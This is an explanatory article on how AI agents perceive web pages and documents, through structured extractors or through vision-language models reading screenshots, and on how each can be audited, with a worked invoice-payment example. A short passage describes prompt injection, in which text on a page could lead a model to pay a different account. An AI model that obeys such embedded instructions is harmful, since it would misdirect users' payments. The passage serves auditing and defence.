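# Tool perception and model perception in AI agents, and which is easier to audit

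## Two ways for an agent to read its surroundings

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting on an environment, such as a web browser, a desktop or a folder of files, using a large language model to choose each action. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a perception-action loop. The agent receives an instruction from a user, observes the current state of the environment, reasons about the next step, selects and executes an action, and then considers the result when choosing the next one. Web agents use this loop to fill in forms and place orders, and coding agents use it to edit files and run commands.

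The model has no direct contact with the environment. An ordinary application sits between the two, and Google's developer documentation for screenshot-driven agents describes the process. The application sends the model the user's request and a screenshot of the current screen. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click at a certain position. The application carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and sends it back, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

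An agent's *observation* is the data it has about its surroundings at one step, and it is nearly always partial. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c), a rule that produces the action a at step t from the agent's internal state h, the latest observation o, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c. The true state of the software is not among those inputs, so the agent acts on a *belief*, meaning whatever it takes to be true of its surroundings when it chooses an action. A belief can be false even though every program involved ran without a fault. For example, a window may change after the application takes a screenshot, or a permission prompt may appear after the model has settled on a plan. A false belief can also persist, because some agents reuse old observations. *SCIENCEBOARD* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025),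 a benchmark of tasks in scientific software, builds an agent's memory from its most recent observations, so a misleading one stays in the model's input for several steps.

### Four steps from the page to the action

An agent gets from observing its surroundings to acting on them in four steps. Capture copies the environment at one moment, as the structure of a web page, the bytes of a file or the pixels on a screen. Extraction turns that copy into separate items, such as a button with a name or a figure with a label. Interpretation determines what those items mean for the task, such as whether a figure is the amount the user owes. Action is the click, keystroke or command that follows.

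Tool perception and model perception differ at the extraction step. In *tool perception*, fixed code called an *extractor* turns the state of a page, file or program into structured data. The extractor may be a parser, a reader of the lists that software exposes for blind users, or a client for an application programming interface (API), through which one program requests data from another. Extractors are usually *deterministic*, meaning they give the same output whenever the input and the software version are the same. In *model perception*, a neural model interprets the raw pixels or text. For pixels, this is normally a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and produces text.

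When an agent works from screenshots alone, the model handles both extraction and interpretation. Chen and colleagues argue that this makes failures hard to diagnose. The model recognises characters, locates controls and judges what it can click within a single internal representation, so it is hard to tell whether the vision or the reasoning went wrong. In their work on *Tactile*, a software layer for desktop agents, Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) describe a related problem with taking actions. A screenshot can show the word "Send", but it usually does not reveal whether the word belongs to an enabled button, or what change on the screen would confirm that the message was sent.

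An agent that uses tool perception still needs a model. Playwright, an open-source browser-automation library with a server for AI agents, supplies pages as structured text, and its documentation describes the language model reading that text and choosing an element. In the usual design, then, a model interprets the data and chooses the action. Code captures and extracts the data beforehand and executes the action afterward, and only these steps can be deterministic.

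### One supplier's page, read both ways

Suppose a company's agent has to pay an invoice from Northfield Paper, an invented supplier. The supplier's web page shows the amount due, £4,310.00, and the bank account to pay, 60381945. The agent must copy both into the company's online banking form.

An agent with tool perception might receive the text below, which follows the format in Playwright's *Snapshots* documentation.

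```
- heading "Invoice 1182" [level=1] [ref=e3]
- list [ref=e4]:
  - listitem [ref=e5]:
    - text: Amount due £4,310.00
  - listitem [ref=e6]:
    - text: Pay to account 60381945
- button "Download invoice" [ref=e7]
```

Each element has a role (heading, list item, button) and a reference such as e7. To download the invoice, the model returns the download button's reference, and the code finds the matching element and presses it. *Grounding* is linking a described target, such as "the download button", to a particular element or screen position. Here the model's part in grounding is to choose an element from a list.

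A screenshot agent receives an image of the same page. At 1,440 by 900, the window size in Google's sample code, that image is 1,296,000 unlabelled pixels. The model has to recognise the characters, work out that the figure beside "Amount due" belongs to those words, and read all eight digits of the account number correctly. To press the button, it returns a pair of coordinates. Applications often shrink a screenshot before sending it, so detail can be lost during capture. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* therefore includes a zoom function that returns one region at full resolution when the text is too small to read.

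If all goes well, both agents type the same two values into the banking form, and an auditor cannot tell from the payment record alone, or from the model's name, which kind of reading produced them. OpenAI offers developers one toolset for screenshots with mouse and keyboard actions, and another for page text and controls. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* includes both, and its documentation recommends element references where a page has a usable structure and coordinates for content that the structure does not describe, such as an interface drawn on a canvas. A single agent may read Northfield's invoice list with an extractor and the invoice itself from pixels, so an auditor has to ask about each reading separately.

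### The range from structured to raw

Several other kinds of observation lie between a labelled record and a bare image. The table orders the main ones by how much of the extraction happens before the model receives any input.

| Observation | What arrives for the supplier's page | What remains for the model |
|---|---|---|
| API data | A record with named fields for amount, currency and account | Choosing the right record and field |
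| DOM | The page's elements, attributes and text, including parts not on screen | Finding the relevant elements and pairing labels with values |
| Accessibility tree | Roles, names and states, as in the sample above | Pairing labels with values |
| OCR text | Lines of characters with their positions | Working out which lines belong together and which are controls |
| Annotated screenshot | An image with numbered marks over regions or controls | Reading the text and choosing a number |
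| Plain screenshot | An image | All extraction and interpretation |

API data require the least interpretation by the model, but the software's owner has to provide them, and a small supplier probably has no stable API. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) notes that without a stable API, the only workable option is an agent that uses the application's visible interface.

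The DOM, or document object model, is the browser's internal tree of a page's elements. Any ordinary web page has one, but it is often too large to manage. The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) cites raw DOM inputs of up to 800,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. Extractors therefore filter the DOM, and whatever they drop never reaches the model. *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark built on the business software Salesforce, includes a sample of the filtered output, a numbered list of links, buttons and input fields with one item per line.

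Browsers derive the accessibility tree from the DOM for screen readers and similar aids. According to the *Accessibility tree* entry in MDN, a reference work for web developers, each object in the tree has a name, a description, a role and a state, such as whether a checkbox is ticked. Operating systems expose comparable trees for desktop programs.

OCR (optical character recognition) software turns an image of text into characters, and it doesn't fit neatly into either the tool or the model category. It is a separate program whose output a person can compare with the image, but modern OCR generally relies on a trained neural network and can mistake an 8 for a 3. Chen and colleagues warn of this weakness in agents that put a visual parser in front of the model. When the parsed state is incomplete or distorted, the reasoning built on it can remain confidently wrong. It makes sense to record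 OCR text as OCR text, as Liu and colleagues do in Tactile, where every candidate target carries a label for the kind of evidence behind it.

Annotated screenshots, which researchers often call set-of-marks images, help with grounding by letting the model name a mark instead of a coordinate. The model still has to read any text inside the marked region from pixels.

Much recent work relies on raw screenshots. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans several operating systems, supports accessibility trees but uses screenshots as its main setting, because every platform can produce them while accessibility data may be incomplete or missing. It reports that agents increasingly operate from screenshots for the same reason. According to *A11y-Compressor* (2026), images preserve rich visual context, but models often struggle to locate elements in them precisely, while structured text allows more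 accurate grounding.

More structured input does not guarantee a better view of the page. Kang and colleagues point out that an agent reading the DOM or the accessibility tree may detect a button below the visible part of the page, which a screenshot agent would find only by scrolling. But the DOM can also expose content that a human visitor would never see.

### Four questions for an auditor

Suppose the £4,310.00 went to the wrong account. An auditor would start with the audit log, which the security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines as "a chronological record of system activities". This record establishes that the agent made the payment. It may also explain the agent's belief about the account number, depending on the answers to four questions about the reading.

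An auditor can check a step with a *replay*, which means running it again from stored inputs to see whether it gives the same result. If the application saved the page structure, the same version of the extractor should return the same lines. The auditor can also submit a saved screenshot to the model again, but the answer may vary. If the application saved neither, the auditor can't replay the step, since Northfield may have edited its page in the meantime.

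*Can its source be traced?* The *provenance* of a value is a record of the page, element, tool and time it came from. For the account number in the sample above, this could be element e6 of the invoice page at a stated minute. A screenshot agent leaves the whole image and the model's answer. Nothing links the eight digits to a region of the image unless the designer required the model to supply one, and that link is itself model output.

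When a page changes and an agent uses an old reference, Playwright's server returns a message that the reference no longer exists, but a click at an old coordinate lands on whatever now occupies that spot. A *silent error* is a wrong reading that raises no exception or warning and looks like a correct one. One of OpenAI's worked examples could let one through unnoticed. A model looks at screenshots of a fictional parcel page, clicks to reveal the pickup details and answers with the locker number and the code, 6249. The script then reads the same sentence from the DOM and prints it above the model's answer. It stops with an error if the details are still closed, but it does not compare the two texts. If the model had answered 6248, the run would have finished normally, and only a person who looked at both lines would have noticed.

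*Can an outsider corrupt it?* The most direct way is to falsify the page. A criminal who replaces the account number on Northfield's site deceives both kinds of agent, and a human clerk as well. Agents are also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, where text or images in outside content make a model follow someone else's instructions. A parser does not act on a sentence that says to pay a different account, but it passes the sentence to the model, which might. Anthropic warns about injected instructions in webpage text and images in the documentation for both of its tools.

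### What determinism does not guarantee

A deterministic reading can still be wrong. Playwright's documentation lists determinism as an advantage of structured snapshots over screenshots, explaining it as "same structure = same interaction", but this describes only repeatability. If a page lists a total before and after a credit note, an extractor that takes the first figure after the word "Total" will return the wrong sum on every run, and a replay would repeat the error. Liu and colleagues observe that accessibility trees can also be incomplete, out of date or misleading.

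Another of OpenAI's examples contains an extractor for a visitor-badge form that shows how such a fault might arise. The code rereads the page's text on each call, but its list of controls (a "Name" box and a "Create badge" button) is hard-coded. This does no harm on a demonstration page that never changes, but on a live site the code would keep listing the button after the site's owner had removed it. Determinism does help once someone has noticed the fault, because a programmer can then reproduce it at will and check that a correction works.

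An agent with a deterministic extractor can still behave differently between runs, because a model reads the extractor's output and the model's own output can vary. Given the seven lines of the Northfield sample, a model could still copy a digit wrongly or decide to download the invoice before paying. Fixing the settings helps only in part. *StructAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for long computer tasks, held the tasks, screen resolution and step limit constant in each comparison, but reports that neither the graphical interface nor a remotely hosted model behaved identically on every rerun. Its developers save screenshots, action traces and verification logs so that others can inspect a run they may be unable to reproduce.

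Designers can at least keep the variable part from affecting the fixed part. *REGAL* (2026), a design for agents that work on company monitoring data, says that a model's interpretation may depend on computed data, but the computation must not depend on the interpretation. Replacing the model or rewording its prompt then leaves the extracted data unchanged. Browser agents follow this rule only loosely, because the model decides which page to open and what to click before the extractor runs. In Anthropic's browser tool, the model also sets the extraction arguments, which determine whether to include all elements or only interactive ones, how deep into the tree to go, and which branch to read. With the filter set to interactive elements, the result for Northfield's page could include the download button but omit the amount and the account number. To replay that reading, an auditor needs the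 arguments of the call as well as the saved page.

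## How structured extractors build an observation and what they miss

A web page reaches the browser as HTML, a text file in which tags mark headings, lists, buttons and form fields. The browser's parser turns the file into the DOM, and scripts then add, remove and rewrite elements. The browser derives the accessibility tree from the finished DOM, and an extractor turns that tree into the short text the model receives. Fixed code performs all of these steps, and each step discards something the model cannot recover from the text alone.

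### From a hundred lines of HTML to two

*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) shows what happens to a single form field. It draws on a year of running a browser agent on people's real work. Vardanyan founded FillApp, which sells such an agent.

The field is a text box for "Total Weight (kg)". Its HTML runs to more than 100 lines, mostly nested containers and styling. The snapshot needs two, given here without their longer descriptions:

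```
ref=38 heading "Total Weight (kg) Required question" level="3"
ref=39 textbox "Total Weight (kg) Required question" focusable focused required
```

The box has no name of its own in the HTML. Instead, an ARIA attribute on the box (markup that developers add for screen readers) points to the heading's identifier. The browser follows the pointer and copies the heading's text into the box's name. The asterisk beside the heading is labeled "Required question", so those words replace it in the name. The browser leaves out the words "Your answer" inside the box because the developer marked them as hidden from screen readers. The browser does all of this by fixed rules, but the result is accurate only if the developer wrote the pointers and labels correctly.

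The numbers 38 and 39 work like the references in Playwright's format, which are unique only within one snapshot. A log entry such as "typed into 39" is therefore close to useless to an auditor unless someone kept the snapshot in which 39 appeared. FillApp's agent adds a version number to each reference so the code can refuse a click based on an outdated snapshot.

### The same invoice from an API

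An API client has less work to do. If Northfield Paper had an API, a request for invoice 1182 might return this record in JSON, a common text format for named values:

```
{
  "invoice": "1182",
  "amount_due": "4310.00",
  "currency": "GBP",
  "pay_to_account": "60381945"
}
```

The client parses the text into fields. A careful developer has the code check them against a schema, which lists the required fields and their types. The code then passes some or all of the fields to the model.

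The record contains only what Northfield's programmers chose to put in it. For example, the API might have no field for a notice on the web page about a change of bank details. Data can also be lost in conversion. If the client stored account numbers as numbers instead of text, an account number beginning with zero would lose its first digit. A schema also checks only the form of a value, not whether it is correct. If Northfield started to report amounts in pence, "431000" would still pass because it is a string of digits.

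### What never reaches the tree

Some applications draw their interface on an HTML canvas, a single element on which a script paints pixels. Vardanyan names Google Sheets, Figma and Canva as applications that work mainly this way. The browser has an element for the canvas but none for the cells or shapes on it, so if Northfield sent its statement as a Google Sheet, a snapshot might list the menus and omit every figure.

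Desktop programs have the same gap. According to *ScaleCUA* (2025), a project that collected training data for computer-use agents, several built-in macOS utilities, most notably System Settings, draw controls in private layers that have no accessibility tree. *ScaleCUA* recovered the missing controls by running Omniparser, a program that detects interface elements visually, on each screenshot. This fills the gap but brings model perception back into the extraction step.

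Missing names are more common than missing elements. In its annual automated check of the home pages of the top million websites, the accessibility organisation WebAIM (2025) found that 34.2% of form inputs lacked a proper label. It also found that 29.6% of pages had at least one empty button and 48.2% had at least one unlabelled input. The share with an unlabelled input rose to 51% in the 2026 edition, according to the trade magazine Retail Focus. These figures are only a rough guide, because agents do most of their work on order forms and account pages rather than home pages.

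Phone apps have a similar problem. In *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined 49,822 screens from AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of recorded phone tasks for training and testing agents. About 43% of the images and tappable controls with no text of their own lacked a written description. Among input controls, such as text fields and switches, the share was 73%, or 69% if the hint text inside a field counts as a description. These are upper bounds, because the tree does not distinguish decorative images, which need no description, from meaningful ones.

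In the same study, among tappable graphics without text, those people used in the recorded tasks had descriptions 9 percentage points more often than the others on the screens they visited. A benchmark built from those tasks therefore tests agents on controls that are easier to identify than the others on the screen, which is a reason to be wary of agents' test scores.

A control may also have an unhelpful name. WebAIM found that 13.4% of images with alternative text had questionable or repetitive text, such as the word "image" or a file name, which a check for empty labels would pass. Helper text can also be separated from the field it explains. Vardanyan describes sites that put tooltips at the very end of the page's code, with nothing linking them to their fields. A person sees the tooltip beside the field, but the model may find it hundreds of lines further down.

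### Layers, pruning and operating systems

A plain list of elements doesn't show that a dialog covers what is behind it on the screen. The sample in *A11y-Compressor* lists the "No, thanks" and "Yes, I agree" buttons of a cookie notice at the same level as the page underneath. It also lists one "Read more" link twice, as a link and as plain text a few pixels away. In one test, an agent had to deal with a privacy dialog before it could book a flight. An agent given the plain list tried to use the controls behind the dialog and failed. An agent given screenshots recognised the dialog but clicked in the wrong places.

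The developers added more fixed code that looks for words such as "cookie" and for elements that have appeared since the previous step, and lists the matches under a separate heading for dialogs. The agent then got past the privacy dialog. The code applies the same rule every time, but it could still miss a dialog that was open from the start and used none of the expected words.

Designers also discard nodes on purpose, because full trees are long. On macOS, *ScaleCUA* keeps only elements with interactive roles, then drops any that have no text or are two pixels or less in width or height. *A11y-Compressor* cuts long paragraphs to their opening characters unless the paragraph contains a keyword from the task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Tactile, which ranks elements and passes along the best candidates, can omit one that becomes relevant later. An auditor can at least rerun rules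 like these on a saved tree and see what they removed.

FillApp's agent trims snapshots in a way that is harder to check. When a snapshot exceeds a set limit, such as 50,000 characters, a small language model reads it along with the conversation so far and chooses which parts to keep. It is told to keep all interactive elements and cut repetitive lists to their first five items. If Northfield's page lists fifty invoices, number 1182 could easily be among those removed. A marker shows the main model which references are missing, and the main model can request them. But the extraction step depends on a model's judgement, even though the output looks like an ordinary snapshot. An auditor would need the trimmed text as well as the page to know what the agent received.

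The same application can yield different trees on different operating systems. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents for blind users of Windows programs, cautions that its results may not carry over to macOS or other systems, where the interface data can be less complete. Some platforms may expose no equivalent tree. Liu and colleagues say that their software works best on macOS and that other systems will need separate adapters. A successful audit of an extractor on one operating system is therefore weak evidence of how well it performs on another.

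### How one production agent handles the gaps

Vardanyan uses date pickers to argue for combining both kinds of reading. In a typical calendar each day is a cell 24 pixels wide, and the vision models in the report often clicked the wrong one. In tests in October 2025, OpenAI's Atlas browser sometimes spent several minutes on a simple calendar. OpenAI does not disclose how Atlas works, but Vardanyan infers from its behaviour that it relied on screenshots. Numbering every cell did not help, because the overlapping labels made the picture unreadable.

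A well-built calendar avoids the problem by giving each day a name in the accessibility tree. But even well-known form builders have unlabelled buttons for opening the calendar. FillApp's agent therefore works from the tree and takes a screenshot when the tree lacks information it needs. It can also send the screenshot to a separate vision model, which returns the regions it finds as lines such as `ref=5 "14 November"`. The main model can use these lines just like those from the browser. The two kinds would also look alike in a log, so the designer has to record which lines came from the vision model.

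The agent completed 45 of the 53 challenges in WebGames, a benchmark of small web tasks, or about 85%. The best agent tested in the WebGames paper scored about 50%, and people score 95.7%. Five of the eight failures needed fine visual judgement, such as matching colours or copying a pattern of pixels. Two were arcade-style games too fast for the agent, and one required precise control of the cursor's speed.

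This is a vendor's test of its own product, and Vardanyan credits the result to the model, the tools and the architecture together, so the score can't be used to tell how much the snapshots contributed. The case against vision may also have weakened, since newer models have replaced those the report tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models do not close the gaps in the tree, because they do not add missing labels to a website's code.

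### Errors that show and errors that do not

Many extraction failures are obvious. A parser raises an exception when the JSON is malformed. A schema check rejects a record with no amount. A *selector*, an expression that picks out elements by tag, class or position, returns nothing when the element is missing. In each case the program can stop before the agent pays anyone.

Suppose instead that Northfield's extractor takes the account number from the second item in the page's list. The site's owner then inserts a new second item, "Customer number 20417733". The selector still finds an element containing eight digits, so the extractor raises no exception and the agent enters a customer number as a bank account. Long before language-model agents, *Design of Automatically Adaptable Web Wrappers* (2011) described how extraction may continue after a page changes and return corrupted data. A rule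 that also required the words "Pay to account" beside the number would have made this error visible.

Silent errors can begin earlier, when a program downloads the page. Web servers attach a status code to each response, and 200 means success. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched 10,307 addresses over three days in October 2026. Of the pages that returned 200 to a simple download, 20.9% lacked their main content. The program had instead received an empty application frame, a test for bots, an error page or something similar. Of the sites that responded to a made-up address, 13.1% returned 200 for it. The 20.9% figure relies on labels from a language model, which was somewhat too strict. In one part of the data, reviewing a sample lowered the estimate from 25.5% to 20.0%.

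A simple download does not run a page's scripts, so an agent using a real browser will get fewer page frames without content. But when a person compared 47 pages with what Zhang's automated browser had captured, the browser had missed the main content of three.

Three checks that need little computation together caught 86% of the unusable responses in the reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the good ones. They looked for text shorter than 930 characters, a redirect to the site's home page, and a close resemblance to the site's response to a made-up address. A language model with no special training caught only 57% of the unusable responses, mostly because it mistook empty frames for content. The model that receives an extractor's output therefore can't be relied on to detect when the extractor has returned the wrong page.

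### How often extraction rules break

Programmers call a set of extraction rules for one website a *wrapper*. In *Wrapper Maintenance*, Lerman, Minton and Knoblock (2011) followed 27 wrappers on 23 websites from May 1999 to March 2000, repeating the same queries every seven to ten days. A manual check of 438 comparisons found 37 changes in the output. Seven came from edits to the wrappers, leaving 30 from the sites, or slightly more than one per wrapper in ten months.

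The researchers also built a detector. From earlier, correct output it learned how each field usually begins. A street address, for instance, tends to start with a number followed by a capitalised word. It also recorded numerical features such as average length and the proportion of digits. For each new batch it computed Pearson's statistic,

q = Σ (tᵢ − eᵢ)² / eᵢ,

where tᵢ is the value of feature i in the new data and eᵢ is the value that the old data would predict. A large q meant that the data had changed more than chance would explain. The detector found 35 of the 37 changes, missed two, and raised 13 false alarms. One false alarm came from stock prices, because most had fallen on the day of the training data and most had risen on the day of the test.

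Such a detector responds to a change in form, so it would catch an account field that began returning street names, but probably not one that began returning eight-digit customer numbers.

*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) uses Python programs to extract answers from live websites. About 5% of the programs needed repair during the evaluation period because a site had changed. A repair agent, which uses a language model to study the new page and rewrite the code, fixed every case. Repair starts when a program raises an exception, returns nothing or gives an obviously invalid answer. A plausible wrong answer does not trigger a repair, so the true breakage rate could be higher than 5%.

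*Web Content Extraction* (Weninger, Palacios and colleagues, 2015) compared general-purpose extractors, which find a page's main text by broad heuristics instead of rules for one site. Their performance also declined as web design changed, although developers had thought redesigns would not affect them.

Maintainers can look for changes in the page as well as in the data. *Automatic Wrapper Adaptation by Tree Edit Distance Matching* (2011) describes tools that keep a copy of the last page on which extraction worked, compare it with the current one and notify a maintainer of any difference. Newer systems try to repair themselves. In *Social-Annotate* (2026), a browser extension for collecting social media data, a language model proposes new selectors and code validates them, with a retry if they fail. This repair method passed on archived Bluesky pages from 2023 and 2026, but its developers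 could not test it on LinkedIn because the page's HTML was too long for the model. Since such a repair replaces the extractor with a new version, anyone who wants to replay a reading needs the rules that were in use when the agent made it.

### The Xerox scanners

Office scanners provide a clear example of fixed code making silent errors. David Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* (2013) describes a construction plan that came out of a Xerox WorkCentre in July 2013 with the wrong floor areas. The scan showed one room as about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it as 14. In a cost table, a 65 had become an 85, which stood out only because the figures in such tables normally rise from row to row. The digits were sharp and well formed. Character recognition was turned off, so no software had tried to read the text.

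The cause was compression. To save space, the scanner's code cut the page image into small patches, grouped those that looked alike, stored one patch from each group, and reused it throughout the page. If a 6 was grouped with 8s, the scan could show a clean 8 in its place. A lossless version of the method also stores the difference between each original patch and its substitute, which corrects such mistakes. Xerox's software seems to have skipped that step.

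Xerox first told customers that they would see no substitutions at the factory settings. Kriesel then reproduced the fault at the recommended quality level and a higher resolution than Xerox required. On 12 August the company confirmed an eight-year-old bug that could alter numbers in every compression mode. Kriesel estimated that the fault affected hundreds of thousands of machines. Xerox's patch removed the pattern matching. In March 2015 Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2, the image format involved, for archival use.

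Rescanning the page was an unreliable way to check for errors. The WorkCentre 7535 made the same errors in the plan every time, so a second scan would have seemed to confirm the first. The 7556 gave different wrong numbers on each run, perhaps because two scans of one sheet never produce exactly the same pixels.

Suppose Northfield posts a paper invoice and a clerk scans it on a faulty machine. The account number 60381945 could become 80381945 before any agent opens the file. OCR software and a vision-language model might then both read the scan accurately, and a replay of either would return the same wrong number. To find the mistake, an auditor would have to check the original invoice or call the supplier.

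## How models read pixels and raw text, and how they misread them

A vision-language model can give the wrong account number even when the scan of Northfield's invoice is accurate. It converts a copy of the scan, often a smaller one, into lists of numbers, then generates an answer that depends on both those numbers and the language patterns it learned in training.

### From pixels to a claim

The first step is often to resize the image. In tests on old Greek and Arabic books, *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) shrank any page larger than about one million pixels. A sheet of A4 scanned at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million pixels, so each side would shrink to about a third of its length. A digit 30 pixels tall would shrink to 10, and the small gap that distinguishes a 6 from an 8 could blur into grey.

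The software then cuts the copy into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, so one patch might hold a whole digit and part of the next. A neural network called a vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, which are lists of numbers. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining steps in a typical model. A connector converts the vectors into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then generates text one token at a time, with each token depending on the image and the text so far. Nothing in this process forces the output to match the characters on the page.

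The model produces clicks in much the same way. It generates a pair of coordinates, and the application scales them up to the real screen, along with any error. Suppose the application halved the width and height of a screenshot, and the model aimed for the centre of a calendar cell 24 pixels wide on the real screen. A miss of 6 pixels in the small image becomes 12 on the screen, which puts the click on the cell's edge. Vardanyan saw Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro struggle with such cells in 2025. He reports that the model still did poorly on small, crowded controls when a grid was laid over the screenshot so that it could name a square such as "4x7" instead of a coordinate. Vardanyan gives no error rates for either method.

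### Where expectation fills the gap

DeepSeek-OCR compresses a page into as few as 64 vectors, which can leave little visual detail. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the model's accuracy came from the image. They rendered 112 English pages as clean images, then made matching pages of random letters. In the most compressed mode, the model's precision fell from 88% on real text to 20% on random letters. In the least compressed of the three modes tested, it fell from 98% to 62%. On pages of absurd but legible sentences, the model misread "Squeaker" as "Square" and "rebound" as "rebroadcast".

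Larger models also relied on context. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, a general-purpose model from 2025, dropped from 99% to 57% on the random letters. PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional OCR program, dropped only from 94% to 90%. Few business documents contain pages of random letters, but account numbers are similar in that the surrounding words do not help predict the next digit.

Lee and colleagues studied this effect in Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. They highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages, shuffled its inner letters and asked the model to read it. In 4.9% of cases, the model gave the correct spelling instead of the one on the page. They also measured how much the model's internal activity differed between the normal and shuffled versions. Of the 20 corrected cases, 19 were in the quarter with the smallest differences. The model corrected no word longer than seven letters, probably because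 shuffling a long word changes it too much.

Poor image quality seems to affect newer models less. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), a November test on diagrams, three Gemini models transcribed the labels and lines about as well from half-resolution or blurred images as from clean ones. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the main model in the test, produced fewer exact transcriptions when the images were heavily JPEG-compressed.

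### Why there is no separate record of the reading

An extractor produces lines of text that an auditor can compare with the page. A vision-language model produces only vectors between the screenshot and the answer, and an auditor can't tell from them whether the model read the first digit of 60381945 as a 6 or an 8.

Attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each part of its input, would not show what the model read either. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the model gave the shuffled word more weight than the normal one in several early and late layers, yet it sometimes still returned the normal spelling. A log of attention could therefore show that the model drew on the right part of the page even when it misread the word there.

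An application can ask the model for a transcription before the answer, which helps separate errors in reading from errors in reasoning. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, 85% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's wrong answers on clean diagrams came with an exact transcription, so those mistakes came after the reading. The share fell to 51% under heavy compression. The transcription is also model output, so someone has to check it against the image before it counts as evidence.

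*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) contrasts a model that asserts a number with a program that checks one narrow fact, such as whether that number appears in a certain region. The program also makes mistakes, but testers can measure how often it wrongly confirms that kind of fact. When the model asserts the number, neither the user nor the software can distinguish a false assertion from a true one.

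### How often models misread documents

Current models make few mistakes on clean print. In 2026, Lee and colleagues had 15 systems transcribe English pages. Gemini 3 Flash got 0.35% of the words wrong, GPT-5.4-mini 0.73%, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.7%.

The researchers then altered about 5% of the characters on each page by shuffling or replacing letters, and scored the models on whether they copied the altered text. GPT-5.4-mini restored the original spelling in 24% of its errors on shuffled words. For olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised in reading documents, the share was 59%, but it misread fewer than 5% of the shuffled words, so it restored only about 3% of them. Gemini 3 Flash restored none. Errors also spread to unaltered words. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on those words rose from 0.4% to 2.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash's barely changed.

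Developers have begun to train models against this tendency. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) describes a model whose vision encoder also learned to reconstruct the image during training. This raised its score by 2.6 points on a test that changes one character in two or three words per page.

Damaged pages cause worse errors. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on 175 microfilm pages from Uruguay's military dictatorship. The researchers told models that accepted free-form instructions not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable parts. Most of the models compared still produced plausible words for a region with no readable text, and the words differed between models. Some models added people to lists of names, and others replaced one person or country with another, usually where the original was clearly legible. The paper gives examples of these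 errors but does not count them, so it does not establish a rate.

Training can reduce such inventions. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) used invoices, identity cards and prescriptions with simulated blur, low contrast and covered areas. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to separate readable from unreadable content beat GPT-4o (2024) by about 28 percentage points.

Handwriting remains difficult for models. *WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 handwritten documents. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 71.9% overall, while people working without aids scored 77.1%. On tables, where the score covers both layout and content, the gap was wider, at 60.4% against 74.8%.

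The same study tried to measure how many errors came from expectation. It counted an error as "prior-driven" if a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the wrong text than to the right text. By this measure, 63% to 91% of each model's errors were prior-driven, compared with 49% for people. Part of the overall gap is an artefact, because harmless differences in how models write formulas also count. In ordinary text, 71% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were prior-driven, close to the 67% for people. The gap was much wider in tables, at 67% and 34%.

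### Wrong digits and wrong fields

A model can score high on word accuracy and still miscopy the few characters that matter most. *Render Before Reading* (2026) compared how Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi-K2.6 copied text from images. Many of the errors involved long runs of digits. In one banking task, GPT-5.4 mini dropped a zero from a run of six in the middle of an account number, and the result still looked like an account number.

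Models can also change how a value is written. *KhatianDoc* (2026), a benchmark of Bengali land records, found that GPT-4o Mini wrote Western digits for 97 of 107 documents, although the pages and the prompt used Bengali ones. The amounts might still be right, but a string comparison with the original text would report a mismatch.

On invoices, choosing the wrong text may be a bigger problem than misreading characters. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite extract fields such as the total and the due date from 900 invoices and advertising order forms. The models got between 52% and 64% of the values right, depending on the model and the document set. The scoring was strict, so an address with one extra line counted as wrong.

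On the 500 real invoices in the study, about 86% of the extracted values matched text on the page, but only about 53% were correct, so at least about 70% of the wrong values matched text on the page. The model might, for example, return the total before tax instead of the amount due. Checking that the number appears on the page would miss this error, just as it would miss a customer number that an outdated selector returned as a bank account number.

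### Does conventional OCR fail more visibly?

People often expect conventional OCR to turn a difficult page into obvious garbage and a vision-language model to turn it into fluent but false text. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested both kinds of system on the same 90 Greek pages and 3,197 lines of Arabic. For each misread word, they checked whether the wrong reading was itself a real word. The table also gives the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters as a share of the correct text.

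| System | Greek: median character error | Greek: misreadings that are real words | Arabic: median character error | Arabic: misreadings that are real words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken (conventional) | 4.1% | 17% | 3.1% | 22% |
| Tesseract (conventional) | 7.5% | 21% | 24.6% | 34% |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 4.1% | 16% | 15.4% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 6.7% | 24% | 20.8% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8.0% | 25% | 17.6% | 40% |
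| olmOCR-2-7B | 6.4% | 32% | 10.5% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.1% | 32% | 11.3% | 50% |

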